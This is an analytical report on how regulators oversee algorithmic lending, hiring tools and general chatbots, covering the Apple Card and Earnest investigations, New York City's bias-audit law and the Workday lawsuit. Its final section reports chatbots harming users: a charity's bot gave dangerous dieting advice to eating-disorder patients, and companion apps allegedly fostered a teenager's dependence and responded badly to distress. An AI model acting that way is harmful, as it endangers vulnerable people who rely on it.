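A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons. Suppose a lender turns down men whose debt payments exceed 45 per cent of their income and women whose payments exceed 40 per cent. A woman at 42 per cent gets a letter giving her debts as the reason, which is accurate but incomplete. To discover the discrimination, she would have to know that men at 42 per cent got loans. Someone who gets credit on poor terms learns even less, because lenders must explain refusals but not the amount or terms of the credit they grant, as the New York State Department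 of Financial Services (2021) noted in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*.

Most mortgage lenders must report their applications to the government along with the applicants' race and sex, so outsiders can compare results by group. Other lenders mostly lack this information because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask for it, on the theory that this keeps them from misusing it. As a result, anyone who wants to test a credit card or student loan model for racial bias usually has to guess applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. In 2010 Congress ordered lenders to collect similar data on small-business loans, but under the CFPB's latest rule they need not comply until 1 January 2028.

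### Proxies and the search for a fairer model

A proxy variable is a permitted piece of information that partly stands in for a forbidden one. Student lenders have used a college's cohort default rate, a government figure for how often its former students default on their loans. Suppose that 60 per cent of a lender's Black applicants and 20 per cent of its white applicants went to colleges with high default rates, and that the lender approves half the applicants from those colleges and 80 per cent of the rest. The approval rates are then

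Black applicants: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62

White applicants: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74

The lender treats Black and white graduates of the same college identically, but the two groups' overall rates still differ by 12 points. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of about 0.84. New York City requires employers to publish this measure for some hiring software.

The gap alone did not make the variable illegal, even before the federal rules changed in 2026. Under Regulation B, a lender could keep such a variable if it met a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory method could not reasonably meet as well. A lender can look for such a method by training many models and choosing the one with the lowest value of

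prediction error + λ × gap in approval rates

With λ at zero, this is ordinary model-building. As λ rises, the search favors models with a smaller gap, even if their predictions are slightly worse. A model with many variables can often rank applicants in several ways with nearly the same accuracy, so the loss in accuracy may be small, though it may be large if the groups' finances differ a lot. Regulation B never specified how much accuracy a lender had to give up.

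Deleting the obvious proxy is simpler but may achieve little. A researcher cited in *Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, testified that some models could infer an applicant's race or gender from other information in the application. Upstart, an online lender, told senators in 2020 that its model used more than 1,500 variables, which is too many for anyone to check every combination by hand.

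Upstart's case also shows that whether a lending model appears fair can depend on the comparison used. Its model sorted colleges into eight groups by their students' average entrance test scores. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, calculated that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that its model had increased access to credit by 23 to 29 per cent for every racial and gender group it tested. Senate staff rejected this defence in *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a review published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. They objected that Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one instead of comparing minority applicants with similar white applicants.

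Both sides could be right about the facts, because a new model can approve more Black borrowers than the old one and still charge them more than equally reliable white borrowers. The staff's comparison is the better test of discrimination, but Upstart's is more useful for predicting what would happen if regulators banned the model and lenders went back to ordinary credit scores. That change might leave many of the same borrowers worse off.

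### The Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman decided who got credit and how much. On 7 November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, even though they filed joint tax returns. He also said customer service could not explain the algorithm. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar experience. Within days, Goldman had raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before appealing.

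Goldman's bank has a New York charter, so the state's Department of Financial Services supervises it and could demand its files. Officials read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. They also obtained data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. The cut-off was sensible because the publicity could have changed how Goldman treated women afterwards.

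The department used regression analysis, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. A simple version of such a test is

outcome = *a* + *b* × woman + *c* × credit characteristics + error

where *b* is the remaining difference between women and men with the same credit characteristics. The New York State Department of Financial Services concluded in March 2021 that women and men with equivalent characteristics had similar results, and that it had no evidence of unlawful discrimination of either kind. Goldman was also able to explain its decision on every applicant who had complained to the department. Many couples had assumed that shared bank accounts entitled them to equal terms, but their credit records differed. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

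Chance is unlikely to have hidden a large gap. If half the applicants were women, a simple comparison of approval rates would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. The choice of credit characteristics matters more. If wives tend to have shorter credit records because their mortgages are in their husbands' names, a lender that relies on those records will give women lower limits, and *b* will still be zero. The department acknowledged that credit scores can carry past discrimination forward, and that its finding did not show that women and men had equal access to credit. The law lets lenders consider credit history, so the department was limited in what it could condemn as well as in what it could measure.

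Outsiders cannot check the finding, because the department published neither its regression results nor the list of characteristics it held constant. It also did not report searching for an alternative model that would have predicted repayment equally well with a smaller gap. But a supervisor with access to the files could at least test an accusation that no applicant could have proved or disproved.

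The complaints were a poor guide to where discrimination was likely. Almost everyone who complained to the department had succeeded in getting credit before, so the result surprised them. People used to rejection may have less reason to suspect that anything is wrong. Besides handling complaints, the department regularly examines all state-chartered banks for fair lending. In the year before the report, its examiners found problems elsewhere, such as loan staff with too much discretion.

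### Earnest and the default rates of colleges

The second investigation ended with a settlement. Massachusetts's attorney general enforces consumer protection law against businesses of all kinds, so her office is not a sector regulator in the usual sense. On 10 July, the office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that the student lender Earnest would pay $2.5 million. Earnest denied breaking the law and admitted none of the allegations.

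The settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes the alleged faults in more detail. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included the cohort default rate of the applicant's college, which the office said made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. A separate rule rejected anyone without at least a green card, the permit for permanent residents, before Earnest considered their ability to repay. Until 2018, employees could also override the model's decisions, with no written policy on when to do so. The office alleged that Earnest then built another model partly or wholly to reproduce those human decisions, and that it never tested its models for disparate impact.

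Applicants could not have worked this out from their rejection letters. Employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that sometimes left out educational factors the models used. If the true reason was missing, they picked another one, so some letters gave a false reason. Later, software generated the reasons. When it failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the applicant had been rejected without being able to see how the model had reached that result.

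Regulators had known about this proxy for years before Earnest used it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2007 | New York's attorney general criticises student lenders for judging applicants by their college |
| August 2012 | The CFPB warns that using cohort default rates may have a disparate impact on minority students |
| May 2014 | The FDIC acts against Sallie Mae Bank and Navient Solutions for using the rates to set loan prices |
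| 2015 | Earnest launches its refinancing loan |
| 13 September 2017 | Earnest stops using the rates in that model |
| February 2020 | Earnest tells senators that refinancing borrowers must be citizens or eligible permanent residents |
| 30 June 2023 | Earnest drops the green card rule |
| 10 July 2025 | Massachusetts announces the settlement |

The settlement came almost eight years after Earnest had stopped using the default rates, and perhaps ten years after the first applicants lost out. The attorney general announced in a press release that Earnest "will discontinue" both practices, but according to the dates in the settlement it had already done so, so the practical effect is to keep Earnest from resuming them. The delay over the green card rule is harder to excuse, because Earnest had openly described the rule to a group of senators more than three years before dropping it. The investigation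 might have prompted Earnest to drop the rule, but the settlement does not show when the investigation began.

Earnest must also test its models for discrimination every year, keep an inventory of them and the data behind them, and retain records of its lending decisions for four years. It may not use cohort default rates or school rankings in any model. The company must send the attorney general a report after an initial review, then one a year for three years, and supply raw data on Massachusetts customers if asked. These requirements create the records an investigator would need to compare applicants. The $2.5 million went to the state, and the attorney general decides whether any of it reaches borrowers.

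The settlement does not give the size of the racial gap or the number of people affected. The closest substitute is Earnest's reply to the senators. From April 2019 to January 2020, Earnest approved 64.2 per cent of refinancing applicants who had attended colleges with many minority students and 73.5 per cent of those who had attended other colleges, according to figures published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. By then it no longer used the default rates, and it attributed the difference to income and credit records. That may be correct, but checking it would require a regression like New York's. The figures also classify applicants by college, not by their own race.

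### The end of the effects test

The legal basis for cases like Earnest's has since weakened. From 1977, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed removing the test from Regulation B that November. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, removed it. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

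The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under employment and housing laws that refer to the effects of a practice. ECOA has no such language, and the Court has never ruled on whether it allows these claims. The earlier regulators relied on reports by congressional committees. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee told courts and agencies they were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". This is strong evidence of what the committee wanted, but it is not part of the law. Defenders of the disparate impact test can add that Congress amended the act in 1991 and moved responsibility for it in 2010 without overturning the regulators' reading.

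GAO (2026) reported that the CFPB also expected lenders to save on compliance and face less legal risk, but said it lacked the data to quantify these benefits. The president's order described disparate impact liability as a threat to equal treatment under the Constitution. Searching for a model with a smaller racial gap is in tension with equal treatment, because the lender has to take race into account while designing the model.

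The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) quotes a lawyer for one group of opponents, who said that credit discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products". This seems to me the wrong place to look for intent.

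A lender's employees may not know that their model uses a proxy for race, so a search for evidence of motive would find none. A lender that knowingly picks a proxy to exclude a group still breaks the law.

Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The plaintiffs in the first, filed on 27 May 2026, include companies that help lenders find and reduce bias in credit models, according to *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), on the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. These companies know the subject well but also have a commercial interest in the old rule. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the new rule while it considers the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court and that the majority there may well agree with the CFPB. The National Urban League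 and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October.

Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advised lenders to keep testing for disparate impact because they can still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* named California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules. For credit cards and student loans, the products in the two investigations above, protection against disparate impact now depends largely on where the borrower lives. State cases may also become harder where they rely on ECOA. Massachusetts argued that Earnest's use of default rates broke state law partly because it broke ECOA, although the state also called the practice unfair in its own right.

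### What bank regulators can see of AI

Federal bank examiners mostly look at AI during ordinary examinations, if their planning suggests that it matters at a particular bank. Officials from most of the financial regulators told GAO that their existing legal powers were generally sufficient. But in some cases the regulators lack a clear standard to examine against, or access to the company that built the model.

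On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their main guidance on models, a 2011 document bankers knew as SR 11-7. The new version is SR 26-2 at the Fed and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it covers how banks should develop, test and monitor models, including those they buy from vendors. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

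The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers conventional machine-learning models that score borrowers. One large bank told GAO that false but convincing output was a key reason banks avoided generative AI in credit decisions, so the exclusion may have mattered little for lending in 2025. It will matter more if banks let such systems collect documents, question applicants or recommend a decision. The agencies said they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

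The guidance also excludes simple rules, because it does not treat a fixed rule as a model unless the rule is based on statistical, economic or financial theory. A bank with a rule like Earnest's automatic rejection of people without green cards could probably leave that rule out of its model checks, though Earnest itself is not a bank. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

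The agencies added that they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow the guidance. Guidance never had the force of law, and small banks had some reason to complain when examiners treated it as if it did. But supervisors work largely through criticism short of enforcement, and evidence from American banks suggests that examiners reduce risk. Examiners can presumably still object to a model that endangers the bank or breaks the law, but they will find it harder to object to poor testing before anyone knows whether the model does either.

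Credit unions, which are lenders owned by their customers, increasingly rely on technology companies for AI, but their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), cannot examine those companies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) first suggested in 2015 that Congress consider giving the NCUA this power, and Congress had not done so by February 2025. GAO also recommended that the NCUA issue more detailed guidance on models. The NCUA has since put up a web page of AI resources, which GAO judged in 2026 to be no substitute for that guidance.

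Access to a vendor matters partly because a single lender may have too few applicants for an examiner to detect a disparity. Suppose 200 credit unions use the same scoring model, and each has 50 Black and 50 white applicants a year. At one credit union, the margin of error on the difference in approval rates could be about 20 percentage points, so an examiner could not distinguish a real gap of 5 points from chance. With data from all 200, the margin would be about 1.4 points, and the examiner could detect the gap. The vendor may be the only organisation able to combine those figures.

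Many regulators abroad do not know how widely their industries use AI. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, April 2026) included a survey of financial authorities, in which only 24 per cent collected data on the industry's adoption of AI and 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years, PYMNTS reported. The researchers called this an "empirical blind spot". A regulator that knew which firms use AI would know where to send its examiners, though it would still have to find out whether any of those firms discriminate.

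In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury in January 2026 for a wait-and-see approach to AI in finance. It asked for stress tests built around AI, and for guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply and which senior managers are accountable. It also urged the Treasury to use its existing power to bring critical AI and cloud suppliers under the regulators' direct oversight. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers when the committee reported. The American credit union regulator has no comparable authority over vendors.

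## Hiring tools under New York City's bias audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software to screen candidates to have an outsider test it for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. By contrast, lenders that test their models for discrimination can usually keep the results private. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial systems of this kind.

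### What employers must do

The law applies to employers and employment agencies in the city that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people. It also covers remote jobs that report mainly to a New York office. An independent auditor must examine the tool each year, and the employer must post a summary of the latest audit prominently on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

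The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts separately. At the top rate, one violation lasting a year would cost 365 × $1,500, or $547,500. The law does not specify whether an employer commits one violation per tool, per job advertisement or per applicant, so the maximum fine is unclear. Wright and colleagues add that the department relies on complaints, cannot open investigations on its own initiative under the law, and is the only enforcer, because rejected applicants can't sue under it.

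Most employers rent their screening software from a vendor. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not a software company based elsewhere, so the employer must arrange the audit. Neither the employer nor the auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data. The employer also chooses the auditor, and experiments in other industries suggest that this can make auditors more lenient.

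Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias. An employer that publishes a result showing severe bias has complied with the law, though the employer may still be breaking federal or state discrimination law. The city's theory was that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, and that employers and vendors would improve their tools to avoid losing applicants.

### What an impact ratio measures

The audit must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Its main figure is the impact ratio, the measure used above to compare approval rates for Black and white borrowers:

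impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool passes 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women to the next stage. The ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, so this tool deserves an investigation. But 0.80 is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. An employer may be able to justify a ratio of 0.70 if the tool tests something the job requires, and a tool with a ratio of 0.85 may still reject women for no good reason.

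The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The same tool rejects 70 per cent of men and 79 per cent of women, so an auditor who counts rejections gets a ratio of 0.89, which makes the gap look minor.

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The audit of such a tool reports each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. Few employers interview half of all applicants, so this ratio may not reflect how they use the scores. Suppose a hypothetical tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 540 men and 460 women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and they are 60 men and 40 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.67.

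Missing data can also hide a gap. Suppose an employer knows the sex of 800 applicants, and its tool passes 120 of 400 men and 108 of 400 women, for a ratio of 0.90. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If this group was made up of 100 men, 40 of whom passed, and 100 women, 5 of whom passed, the ratio for all 1,000 applicants is 0.71. This example is extreme, but the problem is common. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 published audits and showed that the tools' ratios could often fall below four-fifths once applicants whose race or sex was missing were taken into account.

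They also criticised audits that pooled data in unclear ways or relied on test data. Pooling can hide bias because a tool that favours men at one employer and women at another can have a combined ratio close to 1. No audit under this law covers age or disability.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for an audit report and a notice to candidates. The students found audits from 18 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices from 13, about 3 per cent.

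Surveys have found that more than 80 per cent of American employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). It is tempting to conclude that most of the 391 were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues did not, because the city's definition of a covered tool depends on how the employer uses it. The law applies only if the employer does one of three things:

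1. It relies on the tool's output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
3. It lets the output overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer has to publish an audit if it gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight in a hiring decision, and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each. If it gives the score 30 per cent and the interview 40, it doesn't have to, even though the software is the same and the score may still decide who gets the job. The employer itself judges whether it needs to publish an audit, nobody outside can see the weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that judgement.

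A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is still looking for an auditor. The employer may also have posted the report somewhere the students did not find, or read the results and decided to hide them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others should have complied. The law itself created this problem, since a rule covering every tool that scores applicants would have let the students count violations.

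Employers have a reason to interpret the definition narrowly. A published impact ratio of 0.60 could become evidence in a federal discrimination case, which may cost far more than the city's fines. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the impact ratios in the reports the students found were above 0.80. Most hiring tools may meet the four-fifths rule, but employers with bad results are also the most likely to decide that their tools are exempt, so the published audits are a poor guide to tools without one.

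Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports containing the 116 audits. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten of the largest American companies. The city apparently keeps no public collection of audits. Some employers and auditors had replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, erasing the earlier results, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy. An applicant comparing employers would be unlikely to manage the same search, and researchers may no longer be able to find the early figures they would need to tell whether tools have become fairer since 2023.

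### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025 the comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The state's auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. The department's website was also unclear about how to complain. These problems may be one reason Wright and colleagues had heard of no complaints when they published their study. Applicants also need to know that software assessed them before they can complain about it, and few can know whether the employer gave the software's score enough weight for the law to apply.

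The department had also read the audits that 32 companies had published, and found one problem. The state's auditors read the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Even if half of those proved groundless, the department would have missed most of the rest. Because it already had the records, it failed at the fourth of the five steps, understanding them. Its staff did not use the department's formal enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office about possible violations. Even a better reading of the published audits could not have revealed an employer that should have published one and had not.

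None of this looks much like capture. A misrouted call hurts complaints against every employer equally, and poor procedures are enough to explain an unused workbook. The definition of a covered tool is a stronger candidate for capture. Gerchick and colleagues cite a study by Groves and colleagues of public comments on the city's rules, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition and contributed to the omission of characteristics such as age and disability. Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that industry tried to influence the rules and that it succeeded, and the study offers both. A critic would still have to show that a broader definition would have served the public better. The city could reply that auditing every minor use of a score would cost employers a lot and give applicants little information.

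The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to send complaints to the right staff, train them, and write procedures for handling cases. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This last change is probably the most valuable, because an interview can reveal how much weight an employer gives a tool's score. In late November 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) described closer scrutiny as still to come.

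### A rejected applicant sues the vendor

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging that its software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

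A hundred rejections prove little by themselves. If an ordinary applicant had a hypothetical 2 per cent chance of an offer each time, about 13 per cent of ordinary applicants would get no offer in 100 attempts. Mobley needed evidence about other people, and he had sued a company with more than 11,500 organisations as customers.

Workday first argued that it was the wrong defendant because employers do the hiring. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing applicants to Workday, which would make it their agent. If that theory succeeds at trial, discrimination law will apply to the developer, which New York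 City's law does not regulate.

On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join the age claim. Workday had objected that employers use its features differently and that the applicants had different qualifications. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin replied that the central question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages people over 40, was the same for everyone. Workday also warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but she answered that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to leave them uninformed. The standard was low, since at that stage the court looks mainly at whether the allegations are plausible.

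The decision led to a customer list that no applicant could have obtained alone. In July 2025 Lin ordered Workday to list the customers that used the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired, as Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) reported. Workday feared that publishing its customers' names would harm them and help its competitors, so Lin let it give the list of employers that had switched on AI features to an outside administrator, who would use it to check who could join the lawsuit. Mobley's lawyers also received a customer list in October. New York City has no comparable list of the employers its law covers.

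The lawyers were slow to use it, and by January 2026 they had not demanded documents from any employer. Lin wrote in an *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months, and she questioned whether they could adequately represent so many people.

Most of the rulings in 2026 have gone against Workday. On 6 March Lin held that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, not only employees, bring disparate impact claims, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere had decided otherwise (HR Dive (2026)). On 22 June she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history, but dismissed one about Asian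 American applicants on procedural grounds. By 6 July she had refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### Who holds the evidence

The plaintiffs have had less success getting data. They asked for the results of Workday's bias tests on its products, but a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, denied the request on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. Beeler also took into account that Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Maatman and colleagues, who are lawyers, advise companies that use AI in hiring to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing.

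Even a weak audit law has an advantage over a strong lawsuit if it requires employers to post the results, because they then cannot easily claim that the audit is confidential legal advice. A company that tests voluntarily can keep an embarrassing result from everyone, including the people it may have harmed.

Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' records on applicants, because the customers own those records under their contracts with Workday. The plaintiffs had by then demanded records from employers, some of which told them to ask Workday. The plaintiffs did win access to documents that Workday had prepared for federal agencies about its own workforce. These are relevant because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, but they cover only one employer out of thousands.

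More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group, so that each person would have to sue separately, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on whether the software caused any rejections and did not analyse age, which is missing from the data the plaintiffs obtained.

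Workday points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software was not at fault, because the plaintiffs joined the case after employers kept rejecting them. Their failure rate was bound to be very high in both groups, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. A better test would compare older and younger applicants for the same jobs, with the features on and off, but it would require data on applicants' ages.

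Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### The federal agency withdraws

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) could have gathered this evidence more easily than any other federal agency. It enforces the main laws against discrimination at work and can investigate an employer after a worker files a complaint, called a charge. In May 2023 it published guidance encouraging employers to check AI tools for adverse effects on protected groups, intended or not. It later supported Mobley when Workday tried to have his case dismissed, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported.

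The president's April 2025 order against disparate impact liability, which also led to the change in the lending rules, reversed this policy. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC then removed the 2023 guidance from its website, along with a 2022 document on AI and disability. On 15 September 2025 it told its field offices to close every investigation of a disparate impact charge by the end of the month. Workers whose charges rested only on disparate impact received a letter saying they could sue on their own. The EEOC also eliminated the jobs of many of the statisticians and labour economists who analyse such cases, so a later administration could not revive the work just by withdrawing the order.

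The EEOC can still bring cases over deliberate discrimination, like the one it settled in 2023 over software that automatically rejected all older applicants. It no longer pursues cases in which software produces a similar pattern from apparently neutral data, which applicants are least likely to detect. Its strategic plan still lists AI in hiring as a priority, but its oversight of this kind of harm is now largely nominal.

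Hiring has the same tension with equal treatment as lending, because an employer that sees its impact ratio staying near 0.80 has a reason to adjust its choices by group. But employers can also raise the ratio by dropping a criterion that never predicted good work, and they may not notice the harm that criterion does unless they measure the gap.

An executive order does not repeal the discrimination statutes, and private plaintiffs can still sue under them. In her March ruling, Lin was persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the age law protects applicants. One worker has sued the EEOC for closing her case under the September memo. She had complained that Amazon's delivery quotas left drivers no time for toilet breaks, which she said was harder on women.

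Seyfarth Shaw doubts that private lawyers will replace the agency. These lawyers have tended to avoid large hiring cases, which are expensive and whose victims are hard to identify. The Workday case illustrates both problems. The lawyers fell months behind, and 15,000 plaintiffs may not be able to show that the software scored them. In a suit filed in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, another vendor, the plaintiffs rely instead on consumer-reporting law, so they may not have to prove discrimination. They argue that Eightfold compiled reports on applicants without the applicants' knowledge.

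Some states have also passed laws. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect, and since October an employer in Connecticut cannot defend itself by saying it relied on an automated tool, according to Mills. From October 2027 Connecticut's law will also require disclosure of a tool's trade name, its purpose and the kinds of data it uses, which should at least let rejected applicants find out whose software assessed their applications.

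## Chatbots that no sector regulator clearly covers

A hiring tool or a program that reads chest scans has one purpose, but a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Grok serves whatever purpose its user has in mind. The same person may ask it for homework help, pension advice and emotional support. In the United States, people who give investment advice or therapy for a living generally need a licence. The company behind the chatbot normally has none, and may insist that it offers neither service.

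A regulator's authority tends to depend on facts that are easy to establish about an ordinary firm but not about a chatbot.

| What the user gets | What normally brings in a regulator | Why a general chatbot may fall outside |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | A therapist with a state licence, or a product its maker intends as treatment | There is no therapist, and the maker does not offer treatment |
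| Investment advice | A business that recommends investments to a particular client | The maker describes the answers as general information |
| Companionship | Nothing | No agency has ever had this job |
| Images | In Britain, a service that lets users share or search for content | One user makes the image alone |

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that societies often control harm by licensing human roles, such as driver, adviser, doctor or teacher, and that AI breaks this arrangement (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). A licence gives qualified people a reason to look after their clients' interests, because they could lose it.

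At the same hearing, the doctor and broadcaster Kevin Fong described a chatbot that an American eating disorders charity had deployed to help patients. It gave some of them dieting advice that was dangerous for people with their illness. A known organisation had chosen to offer that health service, whereas no one has chosen to offer one when a patient puts the same questions to a general chatbot.

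### Companion chatbots and teenagers

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Companies such as Character Technologies and the maker of Replika sell chatbots for this purpose, and people also use general chatbots this way. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported that two-thirds of British adults use chatbots too, and that children and adults turn to them for companionship.

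In the United States, families acted before any regulator. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company's app was a defective product that made him dependent on it and responded badly to his distress. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused it.

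*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reported settlements in five wrongful-death cases against AI companion companies. A settlement does not establish that a chatbot caused a death, and the Florida judge decided only that the claims could proceed, assuming Garcia's allegations were true.

Causation is hard to establish from a list of cases. If eight in ten children use chatbots, then roughly eight in ten children who come to any kind of harm will have used one, even if chatbots have no effect. The same problem made it hard to see that Vioxx was causing heart attacks. Unlike a drug, a chatbot leaves a transcript. Even a disturbing transcript does not show what would have happened without the chatbot, but a court can read what the software wrote to a distressed teenager and judge whether the company should have prevented it.

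| Began | Who acted | Power used | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Families | Product liability and other general civil law | Settlements, without findings of fault |
| December 2024 | State attorneys general | State privacy and consumer law | Investigations, warning letters and lawsuits |
| May 2025 | State legislatures | New laws on companion chatbots | Laws in New York, California and Connecticut |
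| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Power to order information for a study | Apparently no published report |
| November 2025 | Advisers to the FDA | Advice only | Discussion of possible future devices |

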